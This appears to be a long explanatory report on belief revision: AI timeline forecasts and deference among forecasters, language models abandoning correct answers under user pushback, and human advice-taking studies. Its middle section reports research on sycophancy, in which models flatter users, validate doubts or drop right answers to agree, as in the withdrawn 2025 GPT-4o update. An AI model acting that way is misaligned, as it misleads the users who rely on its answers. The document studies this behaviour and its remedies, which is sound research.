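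The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that METR had spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined score from many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

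Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. An overall speed-up of 1.9 adds 0.9 times the old rate of progress, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7. With the same share, AI alone would give a speed-up of 1.08 if the true overall speed-up were 1.1, and about 2.5 if it were 2.9.

A published forecast can change even when no forecaster has changed their mind. Earlier in 2026, five forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe. Sentinel meant to use the middle date, 2031, as its headline but first published 2039 by mistake. Anyone who tracked only the headlines would have recorded an eight-year revision, although no forecaster had revised their estimate. Real revisions can also go unnoticed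 in this kind of headline, because the two forecasters with the latest dates could both have added decades to them without changing the middle one.

### Overcorrection, late correction or sound response?

The direction of the November revisions is easy to defend, because most forecasts had predicted progress that was too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those in September 2026.

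Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on a cybersecurity test but slightly overestimated it on a coding test. The median forecast for the coding test was 88%, and the best result was 81%.

The size of the revision is harder to defend. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Raising a 4% probability above 50% requires evidence more than 24 times as likely if the possibility is true as if it is false. An estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions is hardly that strong on its own, and METR removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

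However, the 4% came from the model, and the forecasters had always allowed for the model being wrong. They also didn't adopt its new output unchanged. When they kept only the model's runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 moved the forecast later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so "likely in 2027" is a fair summary of the calculations.

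Those calculations are less independent than they look. The filtered model assumes METR's estimate, and the simplest extrapolation projects the recent pace of progress forward. Another method extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual or temporary, several of the methods will be wrong at the same time.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. But he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only somewhat below 50%, so the gap between his estimate and the AI Futures Project's is smaller than the group's latest revision.

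Mowshowitz complains more strongly that people should have revised months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace of development all along, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. A forecaster who ignored those statements until November might revise more than the METR report alone justified, yet end at a reasonable probability because the excess made up for revisions she had missed.

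A large revision can also be reasonable when the earlier estimate was a sensible compromise. Todd says that many of his early forecasts fell halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, because he couldn't tell which would continue. If one trend points to 2028, the other points to 2034, and both seem equally likely, 2031 is a sensible middle date. Someone who then learns that the faster trend will continue should move their estimate three years earlier, to 2028.

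Most of these revisions therefore seem better described as late corrections than as overcorrections. If the AI Futures Project did overcorrect, it may have done so around the end of 2025, when it moved to later dates. In February, it calculated that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would put the takeoff to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. It expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further, which may have been reasonable at the time.

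### What a test would need

Augenblick and Rabin's test for excess movement could in principle settle the question, but it requires probabilities for a fixed event by a fixed date, such as the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Most published revisions are changes in median dates, which can move even when nobody learns anything surprising. For example, if a forecaster always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, her median date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later every year that AGI doesn't arrive.

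Kokotajlo's August forecast has the right form, but it was 50%, and the test can't detect a mistake in a revision that starts at 50%. The test therefore could not show that his November revision was excessive, however large it was.

The test also needs a lot of data. If a forecaster changes her probability by 10 points every quarter, each change adds 0.01 to her total movement, so she would need 300 changes, or 75 years, to reach the suggested minimum of 3. Researchers could instead follow 75 unrelated questions for a year. But AI questions are usually related, because a single report can change forecasts about coding, research and superintelligence on the same day. Adding hundreds of people who answer the same question has the same drawback.

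Each question also has to resolve. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies do slow AI development, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise.

To isolate the effect of advice, researchers would need each forecaster's probability just before and just after she saw someone else's. They could show a whole panel the METR figures behind the AI Futures Project's revision, but show the revision itself to only a random half. If that half changed their probabilities much more, the extra change would be due to the AI Futures Project's reputation rather than the figures.

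### Should forecasters defer to each other?

Forecasters have good reason to defer to people who know more. Staff at AI companies see models before anyone else, and the AI Futures Project has spent far longer on its forecasts than most of its readers could. Mowshowitz's complaint about METR implies that people should have trusted the companies' statements more.

Company heads also have reasons to exaggerate. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that they need to impress investors, and that nobody relies on cryptocurrency bosses to predict the future of cryptocurrency. The commenter would rather listen to forecasters and AI experts outside the companies.

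Todd's evidence suggests that over the past 18 months, superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, outside experts did better but were still too slow, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who heard a leader predict something within six months and allowed six to 18 months would have done quite well. The leaders may still be biased, because people who always predict rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. But their record does show that a known bias is a reason to adjust advice rather than ignore it.

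Deference does more harm when forecasters hide it. Suppose six people on a panel of ten copy their date from the same model. The panel's median will be the model's date, whatever the other four think, and if that date moves by 18 months, the median will too. An outsider who doesn't know about the copying may take the panel's agreement with the model as confirmation that the model is right.

The METR report made a similar mistake possible. Mowshowitz describes many people, including the AI Futures Project, revising their dates in response to it. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence before 2028 a 20% chance, and the report justifies doubling her odds, which raises her estimate to 33%. She then hears that three forecasters have each doubled their odds because of the same report. If she treats their revisions as separate evidence and doubles her own odds three more times, she will reach 80%.

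No study has shown how often AI forecasters overcorrect when experts change their minds. The evidence that forecasters influence each other is mostly anecdotal, such as the reader who follows the Metaculus forecast date. One tournament participant suspected that others had kept their AI risk estimates near 10% because the background material mentioned two well-known estimates of about that size. But the same participant had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% and said that seeing the tournament's results barely changed that estimate.

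Forecasters who share a background can also agree without copying one another. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, asked its members how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The aggregate for all 11 members was 38%, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. Samotsvety separately published the aggregate for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, before joining the team. It was 23%. If the aggregates were simple averages, the other six members would have averaged about 50%. Those six may have been better informed or may have absorbed the movement's views, and it's impossible to tell which from these figures.

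### Changes of mind that people can foresee

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk*, argues that people who expect to worry more about AI once they see advanced systems up close should worry more now. Many people accept in the abstract that AI will become very capable, then feel alarmed when a new model does what they had predicted. If they had really believed the prediction, they would have learned little from the new model.

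The argument rests on the probability rule that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She also thinks there is an even chance that AI will be doing most AI research by the end of 2027, and she expects to raise her estimate to 30% if it is. Even if she would lower it to zero otherwise, her estimate today should be 15%.

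Some experts have already stated how they would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimated a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly. An expert who gives both estimates and thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely and the only possibilities should now say 0.54%. If progress then proves rapid, she should move to 1%, even though this nearly doubles her estimate.

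The rule applies only to changes of mind that a person expects to be justified. Someone who knows that she panics after every impressive demonstration and calms down a month later should plan to discount her first reaction rather than panic in advance.

The same reasoning applies to people who follow a particular forecaster. A reader who trusts the AI Futures Project and is sure that its next update will raise the probability of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 should raise her own probability now. If she thinks a change in either direction is equally likely, she has no reason to change her estimate before the update comes out.

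## Why do language models abandon answers when users object?

A language model may abandon a correct answer when a user objects, even if the user only asks "Are you sure?" Researchers call such an objection pushback, whether or not it comes with a reason. They usually describe the yielding as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. But models also correct some of their mistakes after pushback, and in some experiments they stick to their first answers too firmly. Two opposing errors partly explain these results. A model becomes too confident in an answer when the conversation shows that it gave that answer, and it loses too much confidence when someone disagrees.

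### What a good response would be

If users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, an objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection is three times as likely if the answer is wrong, so the odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the model's confidence should fall to 75%. It should express more doubt but keep its answer.

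How much a model should change its confidence depends on who objects. The table shows what a confidence of 90% should become after an objection from each of four kinds of user.

| User | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Confidence after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Expert | 60% | 5% | 43% |
| Someone who questions everything | 100% | 100% | 90% |
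| Someone with a common misconception | 20% | 60% | 96% |

Only the expert gives the model a good reason to drop its answer, and a model rarely knows which kind of user it has.

Whether the model should switch answers also depends on how many options there are. If it starts at 60% confidence and the ordinary user objects, its confidence should fall to 33%. With two options, the other is now at 67%, so the model should switch. With four, the other three share that 67%, so the original answer may still be the most likely.

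Most experiments use a script that objects to every answer, like the user in the third row. These objections contain no information, but the model can't detect this, so some loss of confidence is reasonable. An objection can also lead the model to work through the question again, which may produce new evidence even if the user supplied none.

### Hidden and visible answers

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compares models' changes in confidence with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. The researchers got a first answer from the model and then hid it from the model, which is impossible to do with people.

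In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In the second, it was told what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers invented this advisor, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx" before the model gave its final answer.

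These choices made 36 combinations, and the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under each. The researchers adjusted the probabilities it assigned to the two options to match its accuracy on other questions, then used them to measure its confidence.

| Advice | First answer | Answers changed | Final confidence in the first answer, compared with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
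| None | Hidden | About 12% | Correct |
| None | Visible | 0% | 21 points too high |
| Agrees | Hidden | Almost 0% | 5 points too high |
| Agrees | Visible | 0% | 9 points too high |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85% | 30 points too low |
| Disagrees | Visible | 39% | 9 points too high |

When the model could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. The model still overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of about 2 when it could see its answer, but seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 points.

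These averages show how the two errors can offset each other. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When its answer is hidden, its confidence falls 2.58 times as far as it should, to 37%, so it switches. When its answer is visible, the advice lowers its confidence by 34 points and seeing the answer raises it by 21. The model ends at 67%, slightly too high, and keeps its answer.

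Stubbornness and oversensitivity can therefore coexist in one model. Which of them a user sees depends on which error is larger at the time.

The hidden-answer results also show that the model changed its answer too easily. Disagreement from an advisor that was right only half the time should have had no effect, but the model switched about half the time when it was 77% sure of its first answer, and more often when it was less sure. With advisors that were 60% and 70% accurate, it switched about half the time even when it was 92% and 96% sure, respectively. A Bayesian would switch only when less than 60% sure with the first of these advisors and less than 70% sure with the second.

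Kumaran and colleagues ruled out a simple explanation for the effect of seeing the first answer, which was that the model just copies whatever answer it sees. They gave it the trivial task of picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 75% of the time and its own correct answer only 9% of the time.

The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, which counts against the other explanation, that any earlier answer in the conversation would have the same effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for six other models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The models' confidence was more accurate when their answers were presented as the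 user's.

Other models also overreacted, but showing them their original answers reduced this by different amounts. With opposing advice, the larger Gemma 3 27B changed 74% of its answers when they were hidden and 39% when they were visible, and OpenAI's o1-preview changed 82% and 36%. Visibility made little difference for GPT-4o, which changed 88% and 84%. Even when its answers were visible, its final confidence was 25 points too low.

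Kumaran and colleagues published a later version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran finds that the confidence a model states in words mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities behind its words better indicate whether the answer is right, but a user who asks "How sure are you?" gets the stated confidence.

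### Correcting mistakes and abandoning right answers

Ordinary users rarely say how accurate they are when they object. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Laban and colleagues tested ten models on seven tasks in 2023, asking only "Are you sure?" changed 46% of the answers on average. Those models are several generations old. The figure also combines right answers that became wrong, wrong answers that became right, and answers that would have changed if the user had repeated the question.

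Language models can change many of their answers simply because they are asked again. When GPT-4o received no advice in the latitude experiment, it changed 35% of its answers if its first answer was hidden and fewer than 1% if that answer was visible.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted the two kinds of switch separately. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, were told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and wrote a reply before choosing again. Lee varied the maximum length of that reply, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives the results for three of the models.

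| Model and questions | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
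| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, science | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

When given room to reason, the two Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Luck alone doesn't explain the corrections, because a model that replaced every wrong answer with another option at random would correct a third of them. These models corrected at least 43%, even though they kept some of their wrong answers.

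The models still abandoned some right answers for no good reason. Qwen3-4B gave up 11% of the right answers it was at least 90% confident in. In the example of the ordinary user, it should have kept all of them.

Whether pushback helps overall also depends on the model's initial accuracy. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, pushback raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below c / (c + k). On the science questions, OLMo-2 corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.8% of its right ones. Because 77% of its initial answers were right, it abandoned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, although the difference was within the range of chance.

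Abandoning answers when users object is a problem for very accurate models because most of their answers are right to begin with. If a model is right 97% of the time and a user objects to every answer, the objections will make it less accurate unless it corrects wrong answers at more than 32 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. If users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones, the required ratio falls to about 11.

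*Not One Belief* (2026) reports less encouraging results. When models had to recall short facts, empty challenges made them abandon right answers. Neither these challenges nor repeating the question helped them correct wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference from Lee's results. A model can work through a multiple-choice question again by comparing the options, but reasoning won't supply a name or date it doesn't know.

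### Current models

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test, which covers eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Huang and Zhang replayed short conversations in which a model had answered a question and the user added one line before asking for the answer again. Because answers can change when a question is simply repeated, they also ran each conversation without the added line and subtracted this baseline rate of change. The baseline rate reached 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on long arithmetic problems.

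One set of questions described everyday moral situations and asked whether the narrator had done something wrong. The table shows how many more answers changed when the user gave the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and when the user mildly disputed the answer without suggesting a different one.

| Model | User gives the opposite opinion | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38 points | +5 points |
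| Claude Sonnet 5 | +26 points | +4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13 points | +22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3 points | +15 points |

Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers when the user gave the opposite opinion. Across the models, how much a model yielded to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to how much it yielded to the other, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

Models were nearly 40 points easier to sway, on average, when they were already undecided. That is partly reasonable, since even weak evidence should sway someone who is evenly torn. But when the user gave the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 also changed about 17% more of its answers to questions it had answered the same way in all 21 earlier attempts.

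Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic, where they could tell corrections from mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. In four of six conditions, the share of its replies showing numerical work rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any work, and when the user gave the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models would have a high flip rate, but only Sonnet 4.6 became more accurate.

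Nine of the eleven models ran with visible reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. They may give better results with reasoning turned on, especially on questions like these.

### Objections that name another answer

A user who says "I think it's B" gives a model more information than one who asks "Are you sure?". Gupta and colleagues found that when users named an answer, small open models gave the reply the user wanted 14 to 50 percentage points more often.

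*PARROT* (2025) summarises the results of an earlier benchmark, SycEval, as a sycophancy rate of about 58%, with most of the switches going from wrong to right. Those switches may not be self-correction, because when the model was wrong, SycEval's scripted user often named the right answer, so the model could improve just by agreeing.

The instructions for writing such objections in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) even call for made-up evidence supporting the correct answer. A model that switches to the correct answer because of an invented citation is right only by luck, so researchers need to check the evidence it had as well as whether its new answer was right.

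Models differ widely in how often they give in, even to objections without any content. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models on questions they had answered correctly twice. Such objections changed 39% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 11% from Mistral 7B and under 1% from Gemma 2 9B.

### Does training on human approval cause it?

Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to this process. Gupta and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that both human raters and the automated systems that learn from their ratings favour agreeable answers over correct ones. A model trained to earn high ratings may therefore learn to agree with users.

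In one example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account, says the model had started to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

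The episode shows that approval ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the chatbot's memory feature made the problem worse. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. The complaints were mainly about flattery and emotional validation, and a model can flatter its users without dropping correct answers when they object.

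Training on approval ratings may not be necessary for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found sycophancy in models before any training on human preferences, though a later test of OpenAI's models did not confirm this.

Models can also learn to agree with users from examples in which agreeing is correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on maths problems in which the user gives the right answer and the model confirms it. The model then confirms users' wrong answers too. Although the examples never reward a false answer, they don't train the model to check the user's answer.

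A model could similarly learn that an objection is a good reason to switch answers if the people who object in its training data are usually right, like the expert in the first table. That habit would fail with users who question everything. This explanation is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to measure how often objections in the training data are right.

### Approval or misplaced trust?

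Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models give in mainly because they treat a user's claim as stronger evidence than it is. On this view, sycophancy on factual questions is a kind of overinference, like that of the card players who revised too much after a weak clue.

Researchers gave four current models (two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong option was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the source. But the same claim persuaded models more when it came from the user than when it came from an unremarkable third party.

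The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. If the models were agreeing to gain the user's approval, they should have agreed less when the user wouldn't see the answer, but they agreed about as much in both cases.

The latitude experiment also fits this account, because the models overreacted to advice from a fictional AI advisor that they had no obvious reason to please.

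This doesn't rule out human approval as the original cause. Training on ratings could give a model a general habit of giving way to claims, whether or not a user is watching. Shapira and colleagues' experiment shows what the behaviour responds to now, but not how the model acquired it. They also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any effect of the audience.

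### Do remedies make models stubborn?

A model that never changed its answer would never give in to a mistaken user, but it would also reject every valid correction. A fair test of a remedy therefore has to measure both how often the model gives in to mistaken objections and how often it accepts valid ones.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models. They first measured how often each model dropped a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it fixed a wrong answer after seeing a reference note. They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies in which the better reply kept a right answer under pressure. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B.

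| Questions | Giving in without evidence | Accepting a valid reference note | Accepting the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −27 points | 0 points | −3 points |
| Obscure facts | −42 points | +10 points | +11 points |
| Fact checking | −33 points | −54 points | −49 points |
| Mathematics | −26 points | −18 points | −53 points |

The training worked well for obscure facts, where the model gave in less and learned more from evidence. But on the fact-checking questions, the model became much worse at accepting valid corrections. Two of the other models showed a similar loss on three of the four question sets. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, already gave in rarely, and the training made it give in more.

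Training for both goals at once helped, but not reliably. It failed to improve both behaviours on one set of questions each for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, two for Llama 3.2 and three for Qwen3.

Commercial models show the same tension without special training. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 was harder to persuade than Claude Sonnet 5, but it distinguished less between weak and strong support. Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Instructions not to be sycophantic also made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources.

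Intervening inside a model can have the same side effect. Lee adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its answers, in a version of the test that required it to answer again immediately. This reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6% to zero, but also cut the share of mistakes it corrected from 14% to under 2%, so its accuracy stayed the same. Making the adjustment only when the model's first answer was probably right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The gain would have been 6.9 points if Lee had known for certain which answers were right, so the difficulty is knowing when the model should keep its answer.

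Some evaluations would not detect a model that ignores users who are right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the user prefers a wrong one. Its tests measure how often the model picks the user's suggestion and how accurate it is when the user suggests nothing, so a model could do well on both even if it ignored every suggestion.

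### When a trade-off is worth making

Losing some valid corrections can be acceptable if a model also abandons fewer right answers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied pressure from other AI models instead of users. They told 23 open models that a group of AI peers unanimously disagreed with their answer. On general-knowledge questions, the models abandoned 23% of their right answers for the group's wrong one. On questions that required recalling a specific fact, they abandoned 71%.

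The best remedy from earlier research, a prompt called Reflection, raised the share of right answers that models kept on the general-knowledge questions by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of valid corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Reflection can still raise overall accuracy because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones. If the group is as likely to oppose a right answer as a wrong one, Reflection helps any model whose initial accuracy is above about 66%. If the group opposes wrong answers three times as often as right ones, that threshold rises to about 85%.

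Every remedy that asked for an immediate answer made models better at either keeping right answers or accepting valid corrections, and worse at the other. Asking models to reason step by step before answering improved both, but only in subjects where they could work out the answer. In those subjects, they kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more of the valid corrections. On hard science questions and factual recall, reasoning still improved one and worsened the other.

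Other results also suggest that reasoning helps. Lee's models corrected more mistakes when they could write longer replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well in arithmetic because it recalculated. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) finds that reasoning models give in up to 22% less over several rounds of pressure.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this idea in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. The method rewards the final answer and each reasoning step that makes the correct answer clearer. They report that it improves truthfulness under pressure by 32% to 46%. Unlike a simple instruction to stand firm, reasoning can help a model tell good objections from bad ones, because it gives the model more to go on than the user's word.

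### Where the likeness to people fails

Models and people both favour their own answers. But people usually give others' estimates too little weight, while the models in the latitude experiment gave opposing advice more than twice the weight it deserved. Agreement can make people too confident, but Gemma 3 12B gave agreeing advice almost exactly the right weight when it couldn't see its first answer.

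Some of this contrast may come from the tasks, because the models had to choose between two options and couldn't adjust their answers partway. The visual task with pairs of men also had two options, and the more skilled partner gave way about as often as Gemma did when it could see its own answer.

People and models also seem to respond differently to confidence. Confident advisors had more influence on the people who judged moving dots. But in Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, AI peers that claimed to be certain persuaded models less than peers that only stated their answer. Giving a short reason made the peers slightly more persuasive.

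The clearest difference between people and models is that a model's first answer can be hidden from it. Someone who has guessed 100 coins can't forget the guess on request, so researchers can't easily tell how much of a person's reluctance to revise comes from remembering it. A user can hide a model's first answer by asking the same question in a new conversation, without mentioning that answer or any doubts about it. If the new answer differs, the first was less secure than it looked, but a matching answer may still be wrong because the model can make the same mistake twice.

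## What helps people revise by the right amount?

People can learn to revise more accurately, but most remedies push them in only one direction. For example, averaging their own estimate with the advisor's helps people who usually move too little, but makes them move too far when the advisor is poor. Knowing how accurate the advisor is can correct both errors, though people only partly use that knowledge. Telling people to correct themselves is riskier, because they have to guess how large their error is.

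### Writing down the first estimate

People who write down an estimate before hearing advice are less likely to count the advice twice. Suppose a woman would have guessed 100 coins, but hears her advisor say 200 before she has thought about it. She then guesses 150 and averages that with his estimate to get 175. She thinks she has given his estimate half the weight, but it has had three-quarters. If her unaided guess and his estimate each have a typical error of 10, and the errors are independent, her final estimate has a typical error of 7.9, compared with 7.1 if she had weighted the two equally.

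Writing down the first estimate also makes it easier to undo bad advice. *Overcorrection* describes a study of two job candidates who each had two positive recommendation letters. One also had a negative letter, which later turned out to be irrelevant. People rated that candidate higher, although the valid information about both was the same. They seem to have adjusted for more harm than the letter had done. Similarly, a judge who moves from 100 to 140 and then learns that the advice was invented might overcorrect to 90, but if she wrote down 100, she can go back to it.

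Writing down an estimate mainly prevents overshooting. It could make undershooting worse, since people average other people's estimates more readily than they revise their own. It is probably most useful with a rule for how far to move toward the advice.

### Finding out how good the advisor is

Telling people about an advisor's track record can remedy both undercorrection and overcorrection, because a good record is a reason to move further and a poor one is a reason to move less. But people need the record in a form they can use. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) told students how their advisor had ranked in an earlier test, then asked them to estimate the advisor's average error.

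| Task | Advisor's rank | Actual average error | Students' estimate of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of objects | 1st of 61 | 33% | 23% |
| Weights of objects | 31st of 61 | 150% | 44% |
| Weights of objects | 61st of 61 | 523% | 134% |
| Distances between capitals | 1st of 76 | 22% | 22% |
| Distances between capitals | 76th of 76 | 146% | 58% |

The students knew that the worst advisors were bad but greatly underestimated how bad. In the distance task, students with the worst advisor thought the advisor's error was about the same size as their own error in practice, which was 63%. They may have underestimated their own errors just as much, which would explain why the bad advice did little harm to their final answers.

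Knowing the advisor's rank seems to have helped students who had the best advisor. Their average error fell from 32% to 23% when they revised, almost matching the advisor's 22%. Among students who had the same advisor but didn't know the rank, average error fell from 37% to 29%.

A rank doesn't show how large an advisor's errors are, so a judge would probably do better to ask for the advisor's past estimates and the outcomes, and compare them with her own record. Even with exact figures, though, the people judging moving dots still underused the best advisor.

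A judge who is told the right answers after estimating can build up a track record herself, but this feedback helped people in the dates experiment far more than it helped the pairs of men with equality bias.

Feedback also takes time to become informative. If one advisor's typical error is 10 and another's is 20, the better one will be closer to the truth on only about 70% of questions. Over five questions, the better advisor has an 84% chance of being closer on most of them. If the typical errors are 10 and 12, that chance falls to 61%, so a few outcomes are weak evidence about which advisor to prefer.

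### Averaging by rule

A rule to average the judge's and advisor's estimates prevents people from ignoring advice, which is one of the main reasons they move too little. If the errors are independent, averaging is more accurate than keeping the first estimate unless the advisor's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the judge's, so the rule needs an exception for advisors who are clearly that much less accurate. It also needs an exception for algorithms when the judge has information that the algorithm lacks.

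With several advisors, the equivalent rule is to weight every estimate equally, including one's own. Hütter and Ache (2016) found in *Seeking advice* that people give advice much less weight than this, even when they choose how much of it to see.

In three experiments, students estimated the calories in 20 dishes, saw one other opinion about each and then revised. In two of the experiments, they could look at up to 20 opinions before revising. The 44 students in one chose to see eight on average, and the 58 in the other chose to see ten. They looked at slightly more opinions when the first was far from their own, so people don't simply avoid disagreement.

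Students gave advice more weight when they had seen more of it, but the increase was much too small. Under the equal-share rule, going from one opinion to ten should raise the advice's combined weight from 50% to 91%, an increase of 41 percentage points. The trends Hütter and Ache report imply increases of about 14 points in the first of these experiments and 6 in the second.

The rule was a reasonable benchmark in the second of them, because a computer drew most of the opinions at random from a distribution based on earlier students' estimates, and Hütter and Ache had chosen dishes for which people's average estimate was close to the truth. The opinions typically differed from their average by about 164 calories, so the average of ten would typically be off by only 52. If the judge's own error is also about 164, weighting all eleven estimates equally would reduce it to 49 calories, but giving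 the advice a weight of 0.2, about what the students gave it, would reduce it only to 132.

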